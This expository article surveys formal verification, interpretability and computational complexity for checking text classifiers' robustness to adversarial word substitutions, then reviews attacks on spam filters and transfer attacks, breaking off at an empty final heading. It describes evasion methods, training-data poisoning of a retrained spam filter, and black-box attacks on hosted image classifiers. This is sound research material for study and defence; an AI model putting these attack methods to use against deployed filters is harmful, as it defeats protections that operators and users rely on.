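# Formal verification and interpretability as grounds for trusting neural networks under adversarial attack

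## What it means to trust a language system under attack

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories. Spam filters do this, as do sentiment analysis programs, which tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Most text classifiers are now neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour comes from training on examples. They are accurate on ordinary text, but an attacker can often cause a wrong answer by altering a few characters or words. Researchers have tried to restore confidence in two ways. In formal verification, they try to prove mathematically that no alteration of a stated kind changes the output. In interpretability, they try to explain, in terms people can understand, how the network arrives at its output.

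In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained networks to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One network labelled this sentence positive: "it's the kind of pigeonhole-resisting romp that hollywood too rarely provides." Replacing "provides" with "gives" changed the label to negative, although the reviewer's opinion is plainly the same in both versions.

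The altered sentence is an adversarial example: an input that somebody has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) treats the attacker's task as a search. Given a model $f$ and an input $x$, find an $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, x') \leq \epsilon,$$

where $d$ measures how different the two inputs are and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed.

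How far a language system can be trusted under attack depends greatly on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. A threat model states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Huang and colleagues let the attacker replace up to a fixed number of words with synonyms from a paraphrase database. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker has inside information such as the model's parameters, from black-box attacks, where the attacker can only submit inputs and watch the outputs.

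The same kind of model can appear robust or fragile depending on the threat model. *HotFlip* (2017) introduced a white-box attack and strictly limited which words could replace which. With one or two replacements, the attack fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) let the attacker replace every word of a film review at once, each with one of a handful of similar words. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 89% on unaltered reviews to 7.9% under that attack.

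The definition also assumes that the correct answer has stayed the same, and with text only a human reader can judge that. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) notes that a synonym can shift the meaning of a sentence, although earlier human evaluations found that most such examples keep their meaning and label. Another of Huang and colleagues' examples changes "fails loudly" to "fails aloud", which is doubtful English. A designer can't avoid the problem by making the model treat all similar words as identical. Jia and colleagues calculated that linking each word to its neighbours, and those neighbours to theirs, would put 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary in one class, including both "good" and "terrible".

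The problem persists in larger models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) still describes language models as vulnerable to small edits to characters and words. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tested automated attacks on two large models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, in four classification tasks and found that text written to deceive one model tended to deceive others.

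### Rules, word weights and networks

Language systems fall into three broad families, and the review sentence would fare differently in each.

In a rule-based system, people write the procedure. For *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan asked two graduate students to list words that signal praise or complaint in film reviews, and turned each list into a program that counts the two kinds. Neither list contains any word of the "romp" sentence. Both programs would count zero words of each kind and fall back on a default, before and after the swap, and anyone can confirm this by reading the lists. Ignoring unlisted words protects these programs from the swap, but it also makes them poor classifiers. They got 58% and 64% of reviews right, where guessing gets 50%. More elaborate rule systems exist, such as *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014), which comb
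ines a scored word list with five rules about how grammar expresses and strengthens sentiment.

A statistical model keeps the idea of a word list but learns the importance of each word from labelled examples. In the simplest version, each word $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the program adds up the weights of the words present:

$$s = b + \sum_{i \in \text{sentence}} w_i .$$

The classifier adds up the weights of the words in a sentence and labels the sentence positive if the total, $s$, is above zero. Replacing "provides" with "gives" changes $s$ by exactly $w_{\text{gives}} - w_{\text{provides}}$, whatever else the sentence contains, so those two weights and the original total determine whether the label flips. Pang and colleagues' best model of this sort used 16,165 word features and reached 82.9% accuracy.

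A deep neural network starts by turning each word into a word embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar words tend to have similar numbers. Jia and colleagues began with 300 numbers per word. These numbers then pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds constants, and applies a simple function to every result. A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

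$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives a network with one input that computes $\max(0, 2x+1)$; an input of 3 produces 7, and an input of −3 produces 0. If $z_0$ stands for the embedded sentence, then layer $k$ of a larger network computes

$$z_k = \text{ReLU}(W_k z_{k-1} + b_k),$$

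where $W_k$ is a table of weights and $b_k$ a list of constants. The last layer usually omits the ReLU and produces one score per category. The category with the highest score becomes the label.

Without the ReLU, the layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and the network would be as easy to analyse as the statistical model. The ReLU makes the effect of one word depend on the others. Suppose one unit computes $\max(0, u + v - 1)$, where $u$ comes from the word under attack and $v$ from the rest of the sentence. If $v$ is 0, the unit outputs zero whether $u$ is 0.2 or 0.8. If $v$ is 1, raising $u$ from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the output by 0.6. A network contains thousands of such units or far more, and each layer's output feeds the next, so we can't compare "provides" and "gives" by looking up one number for each. Zhang and colleagues connect the difficulty of judging a network's robustness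 to the difficulty of telling what any single unit has learned.

### Local robustness

The property at stake in the "romp" example is local robustness, meaning that a model's decision stays the same for every input in a defined neighbourhood of one given input. For an input $x_0$ with correct label $y_0$, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) writes it as

$$\forall x' \in B_\epsilon(x_0): \ \arg\max_j f(x')_j = y_0, \qquad B_\epsilon(x_0) = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_\infty \leq \epsilon\}.$$

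If each number in $x'$ differs from the corresponding number in $x_0$ by at most $\epsilon$, the highest-scoring category is still $y_0$.

This version suits images because the numbers are pixel values, and a slightly altered image is still an image. But a point close to an embedded sentence usually corresponds to no sentence at all. In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) found this problem with a classifier for questions put to a chatbot. The largest $\epsilon$ for which they could prove robustness was 0.001, while the closest sentences in their data were about 0.05 apart, so the proof probably covers no real sentence except the original.

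For text, then, it often makes more sense to build the neighbourhood out of words. Jia and colleagues give each position $i$ in a sentence $x$ a set $S(x,i)$ of permitted words, which includes the original word. Robustness becomes

$$\forall \tilde{x} \text{ with } \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for all } i: \ \arg\max_j f(\tilde{x})_j = y .$$

Each of these formulas is a specification, a precise statement of the property to be proved and the inputs it covers. Both are local, so a proof for the "romp" sentence implies nothing about the next review. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that designers typically care little about a single neighbourhood and want to know about all the relevant ones.

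### Why a failed attack proves little

One bad $x'$ refutes a statement that begins "for every". Failing to find one leaves the statement open, unless the search covered everything.

The "romp" sentence is an example of this. Huang and colleagues first attacked it with HotFlip, which uses the model's gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes as its input changes, to estimate which replacement would do the most harm. The estimate was wrong in this case, and the attack failed. The researchers found the harmful swap only by running the network on every permitted variant.

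They then measured how often this happens. One of their networks had gone through adversarial training, in which the training data include attacked sentences. With up to three typing errors allowed per sentence, it classified 74.9% of test sentences correctly under the HotFlip attack. When the researchers checked every permitted combination of errors, the figure was 25.8%, so HotFlip had missed a successful attack on about half of all test sentences. With synonyms in place of typing errors, the gap was much smaller, 76.8% against 74.6%, but there were also far fewer variants, at most 5,136 per sentence compared with more than 1.4 million for typing errors.

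Checking every variant is a valid proof when there are few of them. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 variants under the typing-error rules, which a computer can check quickly. The film reviews that Jia and colleagues studied have a median of $10^{31}$ variants. At a billion checks per second, one such review would take around 300 trillion years. Any proof at that scale has to cover the whole set at once.

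Programs that attempt this are called verifiers, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) allows them three answers: proved, refuted by a counterexample, or inconclusive. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Soundness gives a proof its value, but it is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that always answered "inconclusive" would be sound. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, complete verifiers struggle with large networks because their running time grows exponentially, while incomplete ones lose so much precision on deep networks that they often fail to prove true properties. Some verifiers also relax soundness slightly. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe probabilistic verifiers that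 may wrongly report success, typically with a probability of 0.01%.

An attack and a sound verifier can together bound the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust within the threat model, is a lower bound. Jia and colleagues report both for film reviews. For a network that they trained specifically to make proofs easy, the bounds were 74.2% and 75.0%, which leaves little uncertainty. For a network trained on extra reviews with random word swaps, they were 0.3% and 35.2%, so that network might be almost defenceless or moderately robust.

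### Testing, verification, validation and interpretability

Testing shows whether a model behaves correctly on the particular inputs somebody tried, while formal verification determines whether a stated property holds for every input in a defined set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) makes the same distinction between testing one input and proving a property over a whole region.

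Validation means gathering evidence that a system does what its users need, and it can fail even when a proof succeeds. Casadio and colleagues consider a chatbot that the law requires to admit, when asked, that it is a machine. A tester might type in "Are you a robot?" and a few dozen rephrasings, while a verifier might prove that the network recognises every point in some region of embedding space as such a question. The proof does not show that the region contains all the ways people really ask, and nothing else. When the researchers had a language model rephrase one such question, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which does not ask whether the speaker is a machine. If the region included that sentence, the proof would guarantee that the network misclassifies it. Casadio and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between regions of numbers and the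 meanings of sentences the embedding gap.

A verifier also needs a property to check. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can mathematically define correct translation from English into Hindi, or what it is to recognise a cat, and that people use deep learning for such tasks for this reason. Proving a network fully correct is therefore unrealistic. Researchers can instead prove selected properties, though Albarghouthi, among others, thinks choosing them is harder than proving them.

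Interpretability research examines how a model reaches its output. Specifications like those above constrain only inputs and outputs, so two networks could satisfy the same one through quite different computations. An explanation of why "gives" changed the output might reveal whether the same weakness affects other sentences, including those that no specification covers. It might equally help an attacker. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses HotFlip to illustrate how closely explanation and attack are related, since gradients that help explain which words affect a model's output can also guide the choice of which word to replace.

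People can read a rule or a word weight and work out how swapping a word will change the output, but they cannot do this with a network of any useful size. A proof can replace reading, but only for a property that somebody has managed to write down, such as that a review's classification stays the same when its words are replaced with synonyms from a permitted list. Interpretability researchers hope to cover what proofs cannot, but their explanations would have to match what the network computes, including on inputs that an attacker has chosen.

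## What complexity theory says about which models can be checked

The case for rules comes largely from people who build and sell language software. Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013), in *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!*, looked at entity extraction, the task of finding names of people, companies and products in text. Only six of the 177 research papers they examined relied purely on rules, compared with 45% of commercial vendors and 67% of large vendors. They worked at IBM, and think the vendors have good reasons. Rules are easy to read, and an engineer can trace an error to the rule that caused it. If a customer wants names without titles such as "Dr", the engineer removes a few rules, whereas a learned model would need retraining.

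This supports only half of the usual claim, because Chiticariu and colleagues had statistical learned models in mind and list them as opaque. Their argument is also mainly about maintenance. An engineer who can trace an error after a customer reports it can't necessarily rule out errors that an attacker has yet to find.

JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a report by scientists who advise the US government, explains why deep networks might be hard to validate. A network has millions or billions of weights, and their values depend on the training data and even on the order of the examples. Two networks trained differently for the same job will probably give different outputs on unusual inputs. JASON concludes that "the response of the network to all possible inputs is unknowable". It suggests making networks components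 of larger systems, in which other parts supervise them and allow more conventional software checks.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that important decisions call for models people can understand directly, and disputes that such models must be less accurate. In one of her examples, a learned model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 inputs. But her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements. The most readable models can do poorly on text, as Pang and colleagues found with their handwritten word lists.

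All three arguments depend on what a person can follow, which is hard to measure. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more precise comparison, based on how hard it is for a computer to answer a given question about a model's decisions, such as whether changing at most three words would alter the output. If a computer can always answer the question in polynomial time for linear models but not for networks, then linear models are more interpretable with respect to that question. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model and its input. The researchers don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability, but it covers the part of interpretability that matters most for proving robustness.

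### Rule systems

Many filters use regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The pattern `fr[e3]e`, for example, matches "free" and "fr3e". A computer can turn any such pattern into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads text one character at a time and moves from state to state.

Suppose a filter blocks "free" and "fr3e", and an attacker can write "3" for either "e". After reading "f" and "r", the automaton reaches the same state whether the next character is "e" or "3". From there, "e" leads to the blocking state and "3" doesn't, so the filter doesn't block "fre3" or "fr33".

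The check did not require running the filter on each spelling, and it avoids more work as the text gets longer. With 20 characters and five options for each, there are $5^{20}$ spellings, about 95 trillion. A checker only has to record which states the automaton could be in after each character. For an automaton with 50 states, this takes at most $20 \times 50 \times 5 = 5{,}000$ steps. If the automaton could end in a non-blocking state, retracing the steps gives a spelling that escapes the filter. Otherwise, the filter provably blocks every spelling.

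The method also works for infinite sets of variants if an automaton can describe the set. The checker builds a combined automaton that accepts exactly the variants the filter misses, then searches for a path to an accepting state. This search takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives similar results for automata that read infinite strings.

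Rules become harder to check when many of them interact. Imagine a filter for the message "claim free cash today", where the attacker can replace "claim" with "collect", "free" with "complimentary", "cash" with "money" and "today" with "now". The filter blocks any message that contains all three words of one of these groups:

- claim, free, cash
- collect, free, money
- complimentary, cash, today

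"Claim complimentary money today" escapes, and it's easy to find because there are only 16 possible messages. With 300 replaceable words there would be $2^{300}$ messages, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Every known method for finding a message that escapes can take exponential time on some sets of rules.

To see why, let $x_i$ be true if the attacker replaces word $i$. A message escapes if it makes this formula true:

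$$(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor x_3 \lor x_4),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot$ means "not". Each bracket is true when the message avoids the corresponding group of words. Deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a formula of this form is a famous problem called 3SAT, and it is NP-complete. That means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but a method that always found one in polynomial time would give a polynomial-time method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that there is no such method. This is the conjecture P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

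A small nondeterministic automaton, which can be in several states at once, could represent the three groups by following each along its own path. But the checker would then have to track combinations of states, and $m$ states have up to $2^m$ combinations. So it's always possible to check a regular-expression filter, but doing so can take a lot of computation.

Some rule systems let engineers write arbitrary programs, which can make checking impossible even in principle. Whether a program would ever let any message through is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every program. The question can still be answered for a finite list of variants if the program always finishes, since a computer could in principle try each one. Chiticariu and colleagues want a standard rule language that can express most extraction tasks. The more such a language can express, the weaker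 the guarantee that its programs will be easy to check.

### Linear models

In a linear model, each word adds its own weight to the total regardless of the others, so the worst sentence is easy to find by choosing the worst word at each position separately, without trying every combination. A sentence with 20 positions and five permitted words at each, including the original, has $5^{20}$ possible versions, and trying them all at a billion per second would take a little over a day.

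Suppose that the model labels the original sentence positive, so the attacker wants the lowest possible total. If $S_i$ is the set of permitted words at position $i$, that total is

$$s_{\min} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{20} \min_{v \in S_i} w_v .$$

The checker looks up five weights at each of 20 positions, 100 in all, and adds the lowest from each position. If the sum is above zero, no permitted sentence changes the label. If it's below zero, the words with those lowest weights form an adversarial example. The method is therefore sound and complete.

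Limiting the number of replacements makes little difference. If the attacker can replace only three words, the checker computes the largest possible drop at each position and subtracts the three largest from the original total. Barceló and colleagues prove that a greedy method of this kind always works for linear models with yes-or-no features.

Many statistical models also have weights for pairs of neighbouring words, so that "not good" can count differently from "not" and "good". The best choice at one position now depends on the next, and picking the lowest weight everywhere may fail. But a technique called dynamic programming still finds the worst sentence. For each permitted word $v$ at position $i$, the checker stores the lowest total of any opening that ends in $v$:

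$$m_1(v) = w_v, \qquad m_i(v) = w_v + \min_{v' \in S_{i-1}} \left( m_{i-1}(v') + u_{v'v} \right),$$

where $u_{v'v}$ is the weight of the pair $v'v$. Two openings that end in the same word have the same possible continuations, so the checker can discard the one with the higher total. There are 25 pairs to consider at each of 19 boundaries, or 475 in all. The lowest total for the whole sentence is $b$ plus the smallest $m_{20}(v)$.

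Small changes to a model can remove these shortcuts, even when the result is still recognisably a statistical model. Suppose a model counts each distinct word once, however often it occurs. Using the same word in several places might then give the lowest total, so the choices at different positions interact. If the lists of permitted words can overlap freely, finding the worst sentence is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as an NP-complete problem, because the task includes finding the smallest set of words that contains a permitted word for every position. If no word appears on two lists, the 100 lookups are enough again. The problem is also NP-hard in general if the model has weights for pairs of words anywhere in the sentence, not just adjacent ones.

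When the attacker changes numbers instead of words, a linear model has an even simpler worst case. Suppose that the attacker can change each input $x_j$ by at most $\epsilon$. The most harmful change lowers inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, which gives

$$s_{\min} = b + \sum_j w_j x_j - \epsilon \sum_j |w_j| .$$

With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and an original total of 0.4, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 lowers the total to 0.05, and the label stays the same. An $\epsilon$ of 0.2 lowers it to −0.3, which changes the label. This check takes little computation, but it may show that the model is fragile.

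A model can be easy to check but hard for a person to understand. Rudin recommends sparse models for structured data, citing evidence that people can handle only about seven items at once. No one can keep all 16,165 word weights of Pang and colleagues' model in mind, but a computer needs to look up only 100 of them to settle the example above.

### Decision trees and tree ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a message contains "free", and each answer determines the next test. The last answer leads to a leaf, which holds the output. To check a tree, a computer can find the smallest change to the input that would reach each leaf. For a tree with $n$ nodes and $d$ input features, this takes on the order of $nd$ steps, according to *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023).

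Single trees are often less accurate than ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that checking an ensemble can be as hard as 3SAT. They turned each bracket of a formula into a small tree, which in the spam example means one tree for each group of words. A tree outputs −3 if the message contains its whole group and 1 otherwise. A message that contains no whole group totals 3, and any other message totals at most −1. So an algorithm that could always quickly determine whether some input gives an ensemble a positive total could also solve 3SAT quickly.

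Every tree in this ensemble is trivial to read and check. The difficulty comes from adding them up, because a change that helps the attacker in one tree may hurt in another. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) gives a bound on the cost of an exact check. For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, the time is

$$\min\{O(n^K),\ O((2Kn)^d)\}.$$

Two trees with 100 leaves each have 10,000 combinations of leaves, but 100 such trees have $10^{200}$. The other term in the bound helps only if there are very few features, which is rarely the case for text.

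Designers can also avoid the problem by restricting the ensemble. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* introduces "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees' thresholds for the same feature are so far apart that a small change to that feature can't cross thresholds in two trees. The attacker can then choose changes for each tree independently, much like the positions in a linear model. Checking $m$ trees with $N$ nodes in total takes on the order of $N + m \log m$ steps.

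### ReLU networks

The same spam filter fits into a very small neural network. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the attacker replaces word $i$ and 0 if not. The network has one ReLU for each group of words and computes

$$y = 3 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_3 - x_4).$$

Each ReLU outputs 1 if the message contains its group and 0 otherwise. For "claim free cash today", all four inputs are 0, the ReLU for "claim, free, cash" outputs 1, and $y$ is 2. For "claim complimentary money today", $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1, all the ReLUs output 0, and $y$ is 3. Some input produces 3 if and only if some message escapes.

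This is essentially the proof that Bollig gives, using the same formula. It needs one more step if inputs can take any value, since an attacker might then try something like $x_1 = 0.5$. Extra ReLUs compute

$$\text{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5) + \text{ReLU}(0.5 - x_i) - 0.5$$

for each input. The result is zero only if $x_i$ is 0 or 1, so a specification can exclude all other inputs by requiring these results to be zero. A computer can build such a network from any 3SAT formula in polynomial time. Checking ReLU networks is therefore NP-hard, as Katz and colleagues argued in 2017. The organisers of an annual competition for verifiers use this connection to produce hard test cases. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, include a benchmark called sat-relu, which consists of formulas encoded as networks.

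There is also an upper limit on the difficulty. A ReLU is on if its input is positive and off if not. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can search that case for a counterexample in polynomial time. A network with $N$ ReLUs has at most $2^N$ such cases. Trying them all could take longer than the age of the universe, but the procedure always ends with the right answer. In that sense, JASON's "unknowable" is too strong, because the obstacle for feed-forward ReLU networks, in which information passes once through a fixed series of layers, is computing time.

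An attack is easy to check because it is a single input that anyone can run through the network, but some robust networks may have no comparably short proof of robustness. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether none exists is coNP-complete. The competition's rules reflect this difference. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers run.

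Much less is known about networks that use smooth functions in place of ReLU. Bollig considers a broad specification language for networks that may also use the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent, which are S-shaped functions, and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. Deciding whether statements in this language are true is equivalent to a problem about exponentials posed by Alfred Tarski, and nobody knows whether any algorithm can solve it.

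### Other questions give other rankings

Robustness is only one thing people want to know about a decision. Barceló and colleagues illustrate three kinds of question with a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers. A rejected author might ask what minimum change would have led to acceptance. Another might ask which features were enough to guarantee rejection, such as having more than ten pages in a tiny font. Someone else might ask what share of papers that cite nothing from the journal are accepted.

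The researchers worked out the cost of answering such questions for decision trees, linear models and ReLU networks with yes-or-no features:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most $k$ features alter the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee the output? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
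| Is there a set of at most $k$ features that guarantees the output? | NP-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many inputs with these features does the model accept? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains problems that computer scientists believe are harder than NP, and #P is a class of counting problems that they believe are harder still. Networks are never easier to check than trees or linear models. Trees and linear models are each easier than the other on one question, so neither ranks above the other overall. On counting, linear models appear to be no easier than networks, but this is partly because the question asks for an exact count. A computer can closely approximate the count in polynomial time for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for a network.

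Depth also affects how hard the problem is, but the standard complexity classes don't show this because finding the minimum change is already NP-hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer measure of difficulty to show that the problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. Their result assumes that the weights have limited precision and that a further unproved conjecture is true.

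Later work applies the same approach to more kinds of model and explanation. In 2024, Bassan, Amir and Katz compared explanations of single decisions with explanations of a whole model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), which they wrote with Zehavi, examines when ensembles can be explained efficiently. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers models that add up a separate function of each feature, including linear models.

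### Recurrent networks and undecidable questions

A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each word. Because the input can be any length, the argument about trying every combination of ReLUs no longer works. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide for every recurrent network whether it gives some string a score of at least one half. He expects most non-trivial verification tasks for these networks to be undecidable too.

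The proof starts from a probabilistic finite automaton, a statistical model with a fixed set of states and, for each letter, a table of probabilities for moving between them. The probability that it accepts a string is the chance that it ends in one of its accepting states after reading the string. Whether any string reaches a given probability of acceptance is undecidable. A recurrent network can reproduce such an automaton by storing the probability of each state in its hidden state, so the same question is undecidable for recurrent networks.

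The difficulty of checking the automaton itself comes from Post's correspondence problem. Given two tables that each translate letters into strings of zeros and ones, the problem is to decide whether any text has the same translation under both. No algorithm can do this in every case. An automaton can treat the two translations as binary fractions, use those fractions as probabilities, and combine them so that it accepts with probability exactly one half only if the translations match.

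Despite these results, whether a model resists word-replacement attacks is still decidable. If the attacker can only swap words in a sentence of fixed length, a recurrent network with ReLUs is equivalent to a feed-forward network with one copy of its layers for each word. More generally, a computer could in principle check any model that always finishes by trying every permitted sentence, as long as there are finitely many. The question becomes undecidable when it covers inputs of every length.

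So calling a model statistical implies little about how hard it is to check. Checking a linear model with separate word weights takes 100 lookups in the example above, checking an ensemble of simple trees can be as hard as 3SAT, and some questions about probabilistic automata have no general solution. In the easy cases, either the parts of the input contribute separately, or a checker can work through the input in order while remembering only a little, such as an automaton's current state or the previous word. Rules are easy to check for the same reason, but they lose this advantage when they interact enough.

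### How hard is a particular network?

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases in a class, and a network trained to classify reviews may look nothing like an encoded 3SAT formula. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues note that attacks on ordinarily trained tree ensembles may be easy to find in practice. In their experiments, a solver found the smallest change needed for a successful attack in acceptable time for all common models.

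How hard a ReLU network is to check depends largely on how many ReLUs a permitted change to the input can switch on or off. If it can't switch any, the network is linear throughout the neighbourhood, and the formula for linear models gives the exact worst case. If it can switch 12 out of 10,000, there are at most $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ linear cases, which are easy to check. If it can switch several hundred, checking every case is infeasible, though a verifier might still rule out most of them in groups. Difficulty can therefore vary greatly between two networks of the same size, and between two sentences given to the same network.

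## Attack experiments on rule-based and statistical language systems

The calculation in the previous section finds a linear model's worst case quickly, so it can be used to attack the model as well as to verify it. It proves robustness if no permitted choice of words changes the label, and otherwise it produces a message that does. A model can therefore be easy to check and still be fragile, and experiments are needed to show how fragile simple models are compared with networks. Many of the early experiments concerned spam.

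### Early attacks on spam filters

In the early 2000s, the usual statistical spam filter was naive Bayes. It learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent of each other. Its score for a message $x$ is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{spam} \mid x)}{P(\text{legit} \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legit})} .$$

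Each word adds a fixed amount to the score, so the model is linear. Words that are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam lower the score.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which the attacker gains something for each spam message that gets through and loses something for each change to a message. They assumed that the attacker knows the whole model. In the simplest version, the attacker can add up to 20 words, and the best strategy is to add those with the most negative weights until the score drops below the threshold. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before this attack and all 481 after it. When the attacker could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

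A third version set a higher penalty for longer words. Finding the set of changes with the lowest total penalty is then NP-hard, because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing items under a weight limit. This difficulty gave the filter little protection, because the researchers could round the weights and solve the problem in about half a second per email. The filter missed 477 messages.

Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested attackers who knew much less. They used 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled to train two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other using logistic regression, a linear model that learns all its weights together. Their first attacker had no access to either filter and looked for words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in published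 spam. Adding 112 of these words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and adding 149 got half past logistic regression. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them.

An attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed far fewer words. The attacker turns a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time and stops when the filter's label changes, which gives a message that the filter only just classifies as spam. The attacker then adds dictionary words to this message, one per test, and keeps any word that changes the label back to legitimate. With about 4,300 tests, this produced a list from which 20 words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past a logistic regression filter. A longer search, with about 69,000 tests, found stronger words, and nine were enough. The corresponding numbers for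 a naive Bayes filter were 59 and 29 words.

Naive Bayes and logistic regression filters both add up word weights, so they are equally easy to check, but naive Bayes took about three times as many words to fool. Logistic regression was more accurate on unaltered spam, missing 31% less of it at the same rate of false alarms. However, it relied on larger weights, and its most legitimate-looking word counted almost five times as much as that of naive Bayes. In *Adversarial Learning*, also from 2005, Lowd and Meek gave efficient algorithms for reverse-engineering linear classifiers, so hiding the weights of a simple model may not protect it for long.

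Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) instead attacked the training data of SpamBayes, a popular spam filter that owners retrain on incoming mail. The attacker sends messages that contain an entire English dictionary. When the owner trains the filter on them as spam, it starts to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and to block legitimate mail. The attacker only has to know what language the victim's mail is in. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter was no longer worth using for most people. But the messages were so long that, at 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

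A more targeted attack blocked particular emails, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who could guess 30% of an email's words and send 300 messages changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets. Local robustness does not protect against this attack, because the attacker changes the model, not the input. Even a valid proof about the filter would no longer apply once the owner retrained it.

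### Attacks that transfer between kinds of model

In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow trained a deep network and four classical models to recognise handwritten digits. The classical models were logistic regression, a decision tree, a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between categories, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples. The researchers then made adversarial examples for each model and tried them on all five.

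The decision tree was the easiest to fool, misclassifying between 47% and 89% of the adversarial examples, depending on which model the examples targeted. The deep network misclassified between 1% and 38%, including examples aimed at the network itself. Of the examples made for logistic regression, 91% also fooled the SVM. Letting the five models vote helped only partly, since the vote was still wrong on up to 44% of examples.

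The researchers also attacked image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how they worked. They sent each service 800 queries, trained a logistic regression model to imitate its answers, and made adversarial examples for the imitation. These fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89%.

These results don't show that networks are generally more robust. The attack on the network took a single step along its gradient, and later attacks that take many steps are much more effective. The examples made for the decision tree also involved far smaller changes than the others, which may account for some of the lowest rates. All the inputs were images, so the ranking might differ for text.

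### The same text attacks on classical and neural classifiers

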